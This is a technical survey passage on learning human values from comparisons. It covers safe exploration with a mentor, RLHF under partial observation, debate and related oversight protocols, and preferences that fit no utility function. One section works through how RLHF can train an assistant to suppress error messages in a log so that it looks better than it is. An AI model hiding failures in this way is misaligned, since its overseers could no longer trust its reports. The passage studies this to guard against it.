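Kosoy replied to Cohen that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically". In this scheme, the agent can hand any round over to a human advisor. She then chooses the action, and the agent observes her choice and its result. Kosoy calls an advisor "ε-sane" if she meets two conditions:

- She never takes an action that destroys long-term value, such as entering a trap.
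- In every state, she has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

She can otherwise be quite a bad advisor. If there are five actions and no traps, an advisor who picks at random meets both conditions with ε = 0.1. An agent would do badly if it always delegated to her, so the agent has to learn to outperform her.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

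1. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and plans as if it were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each round and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

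The check before each action keeps the agent out of traps. The advisor never enters a trap, so anything she might do is safe. The agent doesn't need to have seen her take the same action in the same state, because it can infer from her behaviour elsewhere that she might take it.

Each delegation gives the agent some information about which hypothesis is true, so the number of delegations is limited. For N hypotheses, it is on the order of

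ln N / (ηε)

With ten hypotheses, an ε of 0.1 and an η of 0.001, this is about 23,000, ignoring constants. A higher threshold would reduce the number but make the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis and enter a trap. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is on the order of ηN, or 1% here.

Kosoy's regret bound covers the agent's whole life, without resets. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds (the horizon) matter. With the best choice of η, the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4). Halving the regret requires a horizon 16 times as long, but the number of delegations over that horizon only doubles.

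The constants are large, though. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and five actions, ε is 0.1, and a non-fatal error loses about one round's reward. Even ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant, the bound doesn't fall below 1, the worst possible regret, until the horizon reaches about 70 million rounds.

The theorem answers Cohen's question, since it limits regret at finite horizons. It doesn't cover cosmic rays, because it assumes that the computer runs the algorithm correctly. It also requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. For more general environments, one suggestion in the discussion of Cohen's post was to assume that the advisor never strays so far from the best path that it can't return. A commenter objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The reply was that most actions that seem reasonable have no significant irreversible effects, so the assumption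 could hold approximately.

Kosoy has also relaxed the first condition to allow the advisor a small chance of losing long-term value. The advisor's behaviour alone may not be safe enough to copy, because an aligned AI might have to stop a dangerous AI, which she couldn't do on her own.

### Keeping the total risk small

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what the agent maximises. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, a human who shows what she would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of getting through round t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

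R(T) = Πₜ μₜ(mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(agent's action)

Risks that look harmless when added up can be serious when the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round are multiplied. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a 0.1% risk in each of T = 10,000 rounds. The agent's shortfalls add up to only 10, well below the √T = 100 that a good ordinary bound would allow. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance, it must keep the risk to about one in a million per round. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as T grows.

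They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another.

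Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. If that action causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about one in 77,000.

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes weren't catastrophic. The VC dimension, a common measure of how hard a class is to learn, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. In the message example, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold interrupts the person for the less urgent of two messages and holds the more urgent one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are somewhat random, so that an adversary can't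 choose each one exactly. Without this randomness, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for thresholds.

The other assumption is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent in situation x takes the action that the mentor would take in x′, instead of the one she would take in x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.01, the risk rises by at most 2 percentage points.

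The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and picks a policy at random according to these weights. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from hers. This limits how often the agent departs from what she would do. Before acting, it also checks whether she has taken the chosen action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks her if she has not. Local generalisation then ensures that any remaining mistake carries only a small risk.

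Plaut and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, an agent facing n features over T rounds has regret on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. For one feature and a million rounds, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on them, and the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation.

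The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If she would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent can match her and still be unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

### High reward without a second chance

Most agents also have a task to perform. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no resets. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the agent enters a trap in the first round and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret can be almost T.

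The proof starts with an algorithm that learns the mentor's answer after every round, and changes it so that it asks in only about k of the T rounds, chosen at random. This multiplies the bound on the number of mistakes by roughly T/k. The agent is then made to ask in unfamiliar situations as well, which limits the damage from each mistake, so that the total risk of catastrophe approaches zero.

The last step doesn't change the algorithm. An agent that avoids every kind of catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor must visit each state with nearly the same probability as she would, so it collects nearly the same reward. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk.

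The result is that both the regret and the number of questions are on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), whenever the process and the mentor's policy meet the assumptions. The following figures are for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Features | Questions | Average regret per round | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 3 | 178,000 | 0.18 | 256 times |
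| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 | 4.2 million times |

With ten features, the agent asks in more than half of all rounds and may still lose half the reward. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. They expect giving the agent examples in advance could improve the bounds significantly, because the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation herself.

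Local generalisation now requires that if two states are similar, the mentor's action in one leads to nearly the same next states, with nearly the same probabilities, when the agent takes it in the other. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an agent that measured similarity by size alone, but under a better description of the spots, the two would not count as similar.

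The agent doesn't need to know this description or the constant L. But it has to measure the distance to its nearest past case perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem.

Plaut and colleagues' agent can handle an infinite number of states but aims only to match the mentor, while Kosoy's can outdo the advisor. Plaut and colleagues also claim that Kosoy's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. The bound in Kosoy's theorem instead depends on the number of hypotheses and actions and on the loss from a non-fatal error, though that loss may depend on the states.

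### A mentor names an action, but H only ranks

A mentor answers with an action that the agent can safely take, whereas H only ranks two options. If plans g and h are both fatal and the agent queries H about them, H can correctly return that g is better, but the answer is useless because g is still fatal. A mentor could name a safe plan c, even if the agent had never considered it.

H can replace a mentor if the machine has a short and complete list of actions. With eight actions, the machine can find the best one with seven comparisons before it acts. If at least one action is safe and H ranks every fatal action below every safe one, the best action is safe. The machine can then treat choosing the best action in each state as the mentor's policy. If this policy meets the assumptions of Plaut and colleagues, their regret bound still holds, with seven comparisons replacing each question to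 the mentor. For one feature and a million rounds, the 32,000 questions become about 220,000 comparisons. Neither of their papers states this result, but it follows fairly directly from their theorem.

It does require H to answer before the machine acts. Wu and Sun's agent runs two policies and then asks the person to compare the results, so it could enter a trap before it asks its first question.

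H must also compare whole futures. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.40 per round, and a risky plan is worth 1.00 but has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that makes this round and all later ones worthless. Over a single round, the risky plan has the higher expected value, 0.99 compared with 0.40. But with 1,000 rounds left, taking the risk once and then doing nothing is worth 0.99 × (1.00 + 999 × 0.40) = 396.6, while doing nothing throughout is worth 400. A person who compares single rounds would therefore approve the risky plan every time, and the machine would have about a one in 23,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe over all 1,000 rounds.

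### A safe option to compare against

If the list of actions is too long to search, or may contain only fatal ones, the machine needs an option z that is known to be safe, such as doing nothing or returning control to a person. Before it carries out a plan x, it queries H(x, z). If the answer is 1, it can go ahead, and otherwise it does z.

Suppose plan e, worth 0.40, is doing nothing, and f, g and h are fatal. With one question about each plan, the machine can reject the fatal ones and approve a, b, c and d. It can then compare the approved plans to reduce its regret, and if it stops early, it loses at most 0.60. No published theorem appears to cover this arrangement, so its guarantees have to be worked out by analysis.

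The closest proved result uses observed rewards instead of comparisons. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This reward is positive in the most familiar situation and changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

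They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if situations can be unfamiliar enough. They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the agent can't find out whether acting is good without risking catastrophe. Their algorithm acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its regret grows more slowly than T when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

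Liaw and Plaut's agent learns nothing by abstaining. A machine with H could abstain and still ask whether acting would have been better, so it could learn safely even in very unfamiliar situations. To ask less often over time, it would also need a form of local generalisation for comparisons, meaning that if x was better than z in one situation, x would have to be nearly as safe as z in similar ones. To keep regret low, it would have to come up with good plans to ask about, since H can't suggest any.

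Wrong answers are more dangerous here than in ordinary value learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model with s = 10, the person prefers the fatal plan h to doing nothing in 1.8% of answers. A majority vote over nine answers reduces this error rate to less than one in a million if her errors are independent, but not if she persistently misunderstands what h would do.

There may also be no z that is safe everywhere. A car can't safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway, and a surgical robot can't safely abandon an operation halfway through. A mentor can choose a safe action for each situation, but a fixed z has to be safe in every state the machine might reach, including those its own earlier actions lead to.

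## What if the human cannot judge the outcomes being compared?

If a machine's plans are too long or too technical for a person to examine, persistent misunderstandings become normal, and a majority vote can't correct them. We assume that the person still has a utility function U, but sees only a part or a description of each outcome.

Let V(x) be the utility the human expects from outcome x, given what she has seen of it. The oracle then compares values of V instead of U.

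Suppose the machine gives her a one-page summary of each of the eight plans. Seven summaries are complete, but the one for plan g omits that the plan will poison a well. From the summary, she would rate g at 1.05, though its true utility is 0.10. After seven comparisons the machine chooses g, and she loses 0.90. Even if the machine sorted all eight plans, repeated every question a thousand times and measured each plan with standard gambles, g would still come first, because all these methods measure V.

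Let x̂ be the outcome with the highest V and x* the one with the highest U. Since V(x̂) is at least V(x*), the regret of choosing x̂ is at most

[V(x̂) − U(x̂)] + [U(x*) − V(x*)]

The first bracket is how much she overrates the machine's choice, and the second is how much she underrates the best outcome. In the example they are 0.95 and 0. More queries bring the machine closer to x̂ but don't shrink either bracket.

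A better algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose plan x is worth 0.50, and plan y is worth 1 or 0 depending on something its summary omits. The human gives the same answers in both cases, so the machine can't guarantee an expected regret below 0.25 however many queries it makes, as with the gamble that the ranking couldn't settle.

### Values that refer to things nobody sees

Kosoy's donor Alice wants to save a stranger, not to receive a letter saying that she has. Defining her utility over what she sees would eliminate the regret, but it would misrepresent what she wants.

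John Wentworth's essay "The Pointers Problem" (2020) argues that human values are functions of variables in people's own models of the world, which people often infer rather than observe. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She won't notice a genocide in an obscure country unless it appears in the pictures. If it does appear and she ranks that world low, the machine may learn only that she dislikes genocides she can see. To do better, it must identify which part of its own model of the world corresponds to the thing she cares about. Such a part may not exist. For example, she might care about the happiness of ghosts, which corresponds to nothing in the real world that the machine could change.

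### How hiding an error can pay

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when a machine learns from such a person by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on comparisons. She sees an observation o of each run and assigns probability B(s | o) to each full run s that might have produced it. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that she compares the average utilities under her belief. The learner wrongly assumes that she saw everything. If each run always produces the same observation, the learner, given infinitely many comparisons, learns to maximise V.

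In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs graphics software, and a person judges its work from a log file. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log is blank, she is 80% confident that the assistant didn't attempt the installation and 20% confident that it hid a failure. If we use made-up utilities of 0.50 for no attempt and 0 for a hidden failure, she values a blank log at 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40.

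| What happened | True utility | What the log contains | Utility she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1.00 | Success message | 1.00 |
| Failed, error shown | 0.30 | Error message | 0.30 |
| Failed, error hidden | 0.00 | Nothing | 0.40 |
| Not attempted | 0.50 | Nothing | 0.40 |

If 60% of attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors is worth 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.72 and looks worth the same. One that hides them is worth 0.60 but looks worth 0.76, so training favours hiding. The assistant would show its errors if the human suspected that more than 40% of blank logs hid a failure. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example and found that the assistant switched at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

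They call this behaviour deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the learned one looks better to the person and makes her overrate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop her from underrating it. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up well informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps. They prove that if no policy that looks best is also truly best, the learned policy must show at least one of these failures.

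A person who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be misled, but this case is considered unrealistic. Beliefs that are accurate for ordinary plans can be badly wrong for plans that a machine has selected. Suppose 1% of a million plans have a hidden fault. A faulty plan has a 1 in 100 chance of looking excellent, because its summary omits the worst part, while a sound plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance. About 100 faulty plans and 10 sound ones will then look excellent. If the machine shows a person only these plans, and she assumes that the usual 1% are faulty, she will be wrong about most of them.

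### Correcting for what she believed

A learner can do better if it is given the person's beliefs about each run. Suppose she praises a robot hand because she thinks it grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. The learner can then attribute her praise to grasping rather than to what the hand did.

This doesn't always recover her values. Let G′ be a change to the return function, which gives each run its total reward. Her answers stay the same if

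Σₛ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

The return function is therefore ambiguous if some G′ other than zero meets this condition and can arise from rewards for individual states. (As before, an added constant makes no difference.)

In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose that the human, on seeing this log, is 90% confident that no errors were suppressed. Her answers then determine only a weighted average of the utilities of success without suppression and success with it. Utilities of 0.50 and 5.50 fit her answers as well as the true ones do, since 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 5.50 = 1.00. A machine that learned these utilities would always suppress errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

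In another example, where the assistant can choose an unnecessarily detailed log, Lang and colleagues show that her answers do determine the return function. They tested both examples with a simulated person, using two sets of beliefs for each. The ordinary learner chose the wrong action in all four cases. The learner that was given her beliefs chose correctly in three, though they attributed one of these to luck because some ambiguity remained. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

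Nobody forms probabilities over every possible run of a complex system, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that a person thinks in terms of features. Let λᵢ(x) be the amount of feature i that outcome x really has, εᵢ(x) the amount she believes it has, and rᵢ the value she places on it. Then

U(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(x) · rᵢ and V(x) = Σᵢ εᵢ(x) · rᵢ

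The learner knows λ and ε and has to find r. In one example, a person reviews four pieces of code, and the relevant features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but she overlooks it. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her feedback doesn't depend on how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and even a function that rewards them fits her feedback.

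Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she notices, removes the ambiguity. Suppose a valid program is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability −5. She gives the new piece 2 − 5 = −3, but gives 2 to the piece whose vulnerability she overlooked. The learner can work out from the new piece's score that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her, and then correct the other score to −3, so she doesn't have to judge every outcome correctly.

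In general, the learner can recover U if it can write the true features of every possible outcome as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in her examples. She must therefore notice each kind of fault that can occur at least some of the time. Prior knowledge can replace some examples. If the learner is given the fact that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it needs feedback on three stories instead of four to find a child's values for four features.

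Their main results assume that the person reports V as a number. If she compared options instead, the learner would have to infer differences in V from how often she picks each one.

The learner also has to know λ and ε. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every pair of functions U and V that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. To imitate the person's blind spots, designers could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it. The proposal also assumes that Wentworth's problem has a solution, because the AI model's representations must contain the features the person cares about, and there is no λ to compute for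 a feature like the happiness of ghosts.

### Treating the human as an algorithm

Another approach is to have AI systems help the person judge. To compare such schemes, Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. In this model, the human can solve exactly the problems that such algorithms can solve, a class called P.

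A scheme "accesses" a complexity class if the human has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer all problems in that class correctly. The human only has to know that the model is optimal, and doesn't have to be able to check its answers.

A model that only imitates the human can solve only problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Letting the debaters cross-examine each other extends this to the larger class NEXP. Some schemes let the human handle texts through pointers without reading them in full, and these reach R, the class of all problems a computer can decide.

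One such scheme, amplification, gets this power by training the model to give the answers that a human would give with the model's help. Given a long computation, the human carries out one step and asks the model for the result of the rest. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. If the model is right about computations with n steps left, the human's answer is right for n + 1 steps, and so is the answer of a model that imitates the human perfectly. The model is therefore right about computations of any length.

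One commenter objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no real model will be optimal in this sense, and proofs about optimal models don't show that real ones are safe. Hubinger agreed that such proofs don't necessarily carry over and that designers also need guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum. A model can fall far short even when errors at each step are rare. If each step has an independent one in a million chance of error, a million-step computation comes out right only 37% of the time.

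Another commenter objected to equating humans with P. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no human can do it, while people can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Hubinger defended the proofs as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each scheme is in theory. This seems reasonable for comparing schemes, but the proofs don't show how many questions a person has to answer.

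### One judgement instead of ten thousand

The problems in these classes have mathematically defined answers, whereas value learning depends on human judgements that no known formula can replace. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that a central theorem about interactive proofs, which let a weak verifier check an all-powerful prover, fails when the computation must consult human judgement as a black box.

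Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore design debates around such judgements. In their protocols, the honest debater must not need much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of queries to human judgement must stay constant however long the computation is. They prove this is possible in several settings, including one where the human's judgements are partly random. In their example, an AI drafts a legal contract, and a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

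Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and its utility is the sum of the values the person places on each. One debater writes down all 10,000 values and the running total after each clause. If the final total is wrong, at least one value or one addition must be wrong, and the other debater points to it. A computer can check a disputed addition. The person reads a clause only if its value is disputed, so she makes at most one judgement instead of 10,000.

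This debate can also reveal hidden faults. In the software example, a second AI system could show the person the suppressed error message. But the system must have access to the error and an incentive to report it, and she must be able to recognise the error when she sees it. The contract example also works only if she can judge each clause alone. If clause 12 redefines a word in a way that makes clause 9,000 harmful, she has to see both.

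According to Nayebi, doubly-efficient debate applies only to problems whose solution has a written record of polynomial length that a human could verify, and it requires the human's judgements to be correct and unbiased. If she consistently overrates one kind of clause, the total will be wrong even though the debaters follow her judgements correctly.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge must read. One debater writes down the output of every step in a computation, and the other names a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the named step and three more for its output and two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s two-input steps.

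They also prove that a judge can't do much better. After reading each bit, she can choose between at most two places to look next, so her verdict after t bits can depend on at most 2ᵗ places in the input. If the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she must read at least 20 bits. Debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the number of bits she must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

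These are bits of text, not value judgements, and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries are needed when the debate must also consult human values. *How to Avoid Debate*, a July 2026 paper, looks for protocols that achieve both kinds of efficiency with one AI system instead of two debaters, also for computations that consult an oracle.

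### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the mistake in a dishonest argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime and divides the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each that the number has no divisors in a particular range. An honest opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim requires finding a divisor, which may be infeasible. The dishonest debater may not know which claim is false either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

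In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to pick out the false one. In the example, it could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. These estimates are compatible with one claim being false, so they don't support the conclusion that the number is prime. A debater who can't tell which claim is false can't show which estimate is wrong.

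This reduces the computing power an honest debater needs, but it doesn't help a person who can't judge the final claims. If a claim is about how much she would value some unfamiliar outcome, an estimate of its probability is only as reliable as the evidence about her values.

### Bits exchanged and comparisons asked

Nayebi's lower bound on communication depends on the number of agents, N, and the number of objectives, M. With high probability, any two agents must end up with expected values for each objective that differ by at most ε. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of

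M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. With 100 objectives, five agents and an ε of 0.01, this is about 16,600 bits, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

For a broad class of protocols in which agents first establish shared starting beliefs and no single bit changes the likelihoods much, the bound becomes M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)). Here D is the number of possible states for each objective, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With a million states and a ν of 0.1, the bound rises from 16,600 bits to about 250 million. Nayebi concludes that designers should agree on a small set of values instead of trying to encode every value.

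These figures are in bits, which are hard to convert into numbers of comparisons. An answer from H is one bit, but the question can contain thousands. A question comparing two 100-word descriptions takes up roughly 10,000 bits in ordinary text, so two such questions contain more than 16,600 bits. The bound would limit the number of comparisons only if most of the information had to come from the human. Nayebi's upper bounds are no easier to convert, because they count messages, and a single message can be a number with infinitely many digits.

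Agreement doesn't guarantee low regret either. If neither the person nor the machine knows about the poisoned well, they can agree exactly on the value of plan g and both be wrong.

### What a question costs

Adding up a fixed price c for each query assumes that all questions take equal effort. If the person has to study the outcomes, the total loss is closer to

R(T) + Σₜ c(xₜ, yₜ)

where the second term adds up the cost of every pair she compares. Nayebi allows for something similar by giving humans and AI systems different times for each evaluation. If two humans take a minute each and eight AI systems a tenth of a second each, the humans account for more than 99% of the combined time. But the time a human needs also depends on the outcome.

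The number of questions can therefore be a poor measure of the person's work. Comptron, the algorithm that compares decisions across k situations at once, needs on the order of n log k questions. Raising k from 8 to 64 doubles this number and divides the loss from unknown utilities by eight. But if each question takes time proportional to k, the person's total work increases 16-fold.

The designer also has to choose between many shallow judgements and a few thorough ones. Suppose reading a plan's summary takes two minutes and studying the full plan takes two hours. The person would pick g after reading all eight summaries, which takes 16 minutes, but a after studying all eight plans, which takes 16 hours. She could also rank the plans by their summaries and study only the top two, g and a. She would then discover the poisoned well and pick a after four hours and 16 minutes.

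This saving depends on how the machine found the plans. Out of a million plans, 110 looked excellent, but only about ten of those were sound. If she studied the 110 in random order, she would need about 20 hours on average to study ten plans and find one without a hidden fault.

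## What if the human has no fixed utility function?

So far we have assumed that the person has a utility function U, even when she makes mistakes or can't see what she is comparing. Regret is undefined without U, because it measures how far an outcome falls short of the best one. Real people may give answers that fit no utility function, or that fit several very different ones equally well. Being asked the questions may also change their answers, and the "person" may be a group of people.

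### Preferences that go round in a circle

Someone has to choose between three flats. The table ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 on each criterion:

| Flat | Price | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If she always picks the flat that is better on two of the three criteria, she prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A utility function would have to satisfy U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x), which is impossible. Once the learner has all three answers, 𝒰ₜ is empty and regret is undefined.

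A learner may never notice that her preferences form a cycle. If it compares two flats and then compares the winner with the third, it stops before the comparison that would reveal the cycle. The flat left out of the first comparison always wins, so the learner's first question determines which flat she gets. Sorting algorithms have the same weakness, because they infer some answers instead of asking for them. Sorting eight plans takes at most 16 comparisons, but ruling out a cycle takes at least 24 of the 28 possible comparisons.

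One repair is to find the utility function that best fits her answers. It helps to know how strong her preferences are, because three different orders each contradict exactly one answer. Suppose she would pay €300 to get x instead of y, €200 to get y instead of z, and €100 to get z instead of x. These amounts split in exactly one way into a part that comes from a utility function and a circular part that is the same for every swap around the loop. The circular part is the average of the three amounts, €200. Subtracting it leaves €100 for x over y, nothing for y over z, and −€100 for z over x, so x is worth €100 more than each of the other two.

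A learner with this function would pick x, but the human would still pay €100 to swap x for z. The function describes little of her behaviour because the circular part makes up six-sevenths of the sum of the squared amounts.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model has a similar effect. If each of the three flats in the loop beats the next equally often, the best fit gives all three the same utility. A neural network trained on comparisons that contain a small loop will tend to give the outcomes in the loop similar utilities and keep the rest of the order roughly right. This makes sense if she wavers between outcomes that are almost equally good, but not if she would pay hundreds of euros for each swap.

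### Choosing by lottery

The machine can also give up on U and aim for a choice that she wouldn't usually swap for any other. Say she picks x over y 80% of the time, y over z 70% of the time, and z over x 60% of the time. Whichever flat the machine picks, she usually prefers another one. A maximal lottery avoids this by picking at random, with probabilities chosen so that she wouldn't usually prefer any other choice to the lottery. *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, a forum post, traces the idea to G. Kreweras, who introduced it in the 1960s as a way to combine voters' preferences. Researchers on dueling bandits call it a von Neumann winner.

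To find the probabilities, imagine two players who each name a flat without knowing the other's choice. A player's payoff is how often she picks their flat minus how often she picks the other one, so x earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against y. The maximal lottery is the random strategy that no opponent can beat. An opponent who always names x must gain nothing on average, and neither must one who always names y:

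0.6 · p(y) = 0.2 · p(z) and 0.6 · p(x) = 0.4 · p(z)

The solution is a lottery that gives x with probability 1/3, y with probability 1/6 and z with probability 1/2. She picks the flat drawn from this lottery over any single flat exactly half the time.

This suggests replacing regret with how often she would pick an option's strongest rival over it, minus one half. This is 0.10 for x, 0.30 for y, 0.20 for z and 0 for the lottery. If one outcome usually beats every other, the lottery always picks that outcome. It therefore picks plan a for a person with a utility function and ordinary random errors.

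Maximal lotteries need more questions, since a learner that can't rely on transitivity may have to ask about every pair. They also ignore how much better the winner is. In the post's example, Ann likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, and her robot thinks each equally likely. It can buy ten of one fruit, or a basket with one of each. The basket is better than ten apples unless Ann likes apples, so it wins two-thirds of the time, and the robot buys it. Ann then gets one fruit she likes, while ten of a random kind would have given her 3.3 on average. (The uncertainty here is about which utility function Ann has, but the rule is the same.)

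### A person who always picks the worse option

Someone with a utility function might always name the worse of two outcomes. She says she prefers x to y whenever U(x) < U(y), that is, whenever −U(x) > −U(y), so her answers are identical to those of a perfectly accurate person whose utility function is −U. They contain no cycles and don't change when the machine repeats a question. If she answers questions about gambles the same way, those answers also meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The machine carries out plan h, and she loses 1.00.

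Nobody is like this about everything, but a machine can't find that out from the answers. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R, because a planner can ignore R and produce the same behaviour every time. So even someone who knew what she would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

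They also cite an earlier result that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. For example, if the machine can't tell U from −U, its safest choice among the eight plans is plan d, which has a regret of 0.50 under both.

Scientists often deal with ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since a short extra step turns any pair into the behaviour it predicts, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs come close to this limit. In one, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is always zero. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing what she does anyway, and greedily collects it. If the true pair is (p, R), then in the pair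 (−p, −R) she has the opposite values and acts against them. This pair takes only a few more symbols to write than the true one, so a preference for simplicity can't separate her values from their opposite.

These proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

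The solution is to make a normative assumption, meaning one about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. The oracle model makes a very strong one, because its rule that H(x, y) = 1 exactly when U(x) > U(y) specifies the planner completely. The Bradley–Terry model specifies a different planner. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it does mean that more calls to H can't confirm the assumption those results rest on.

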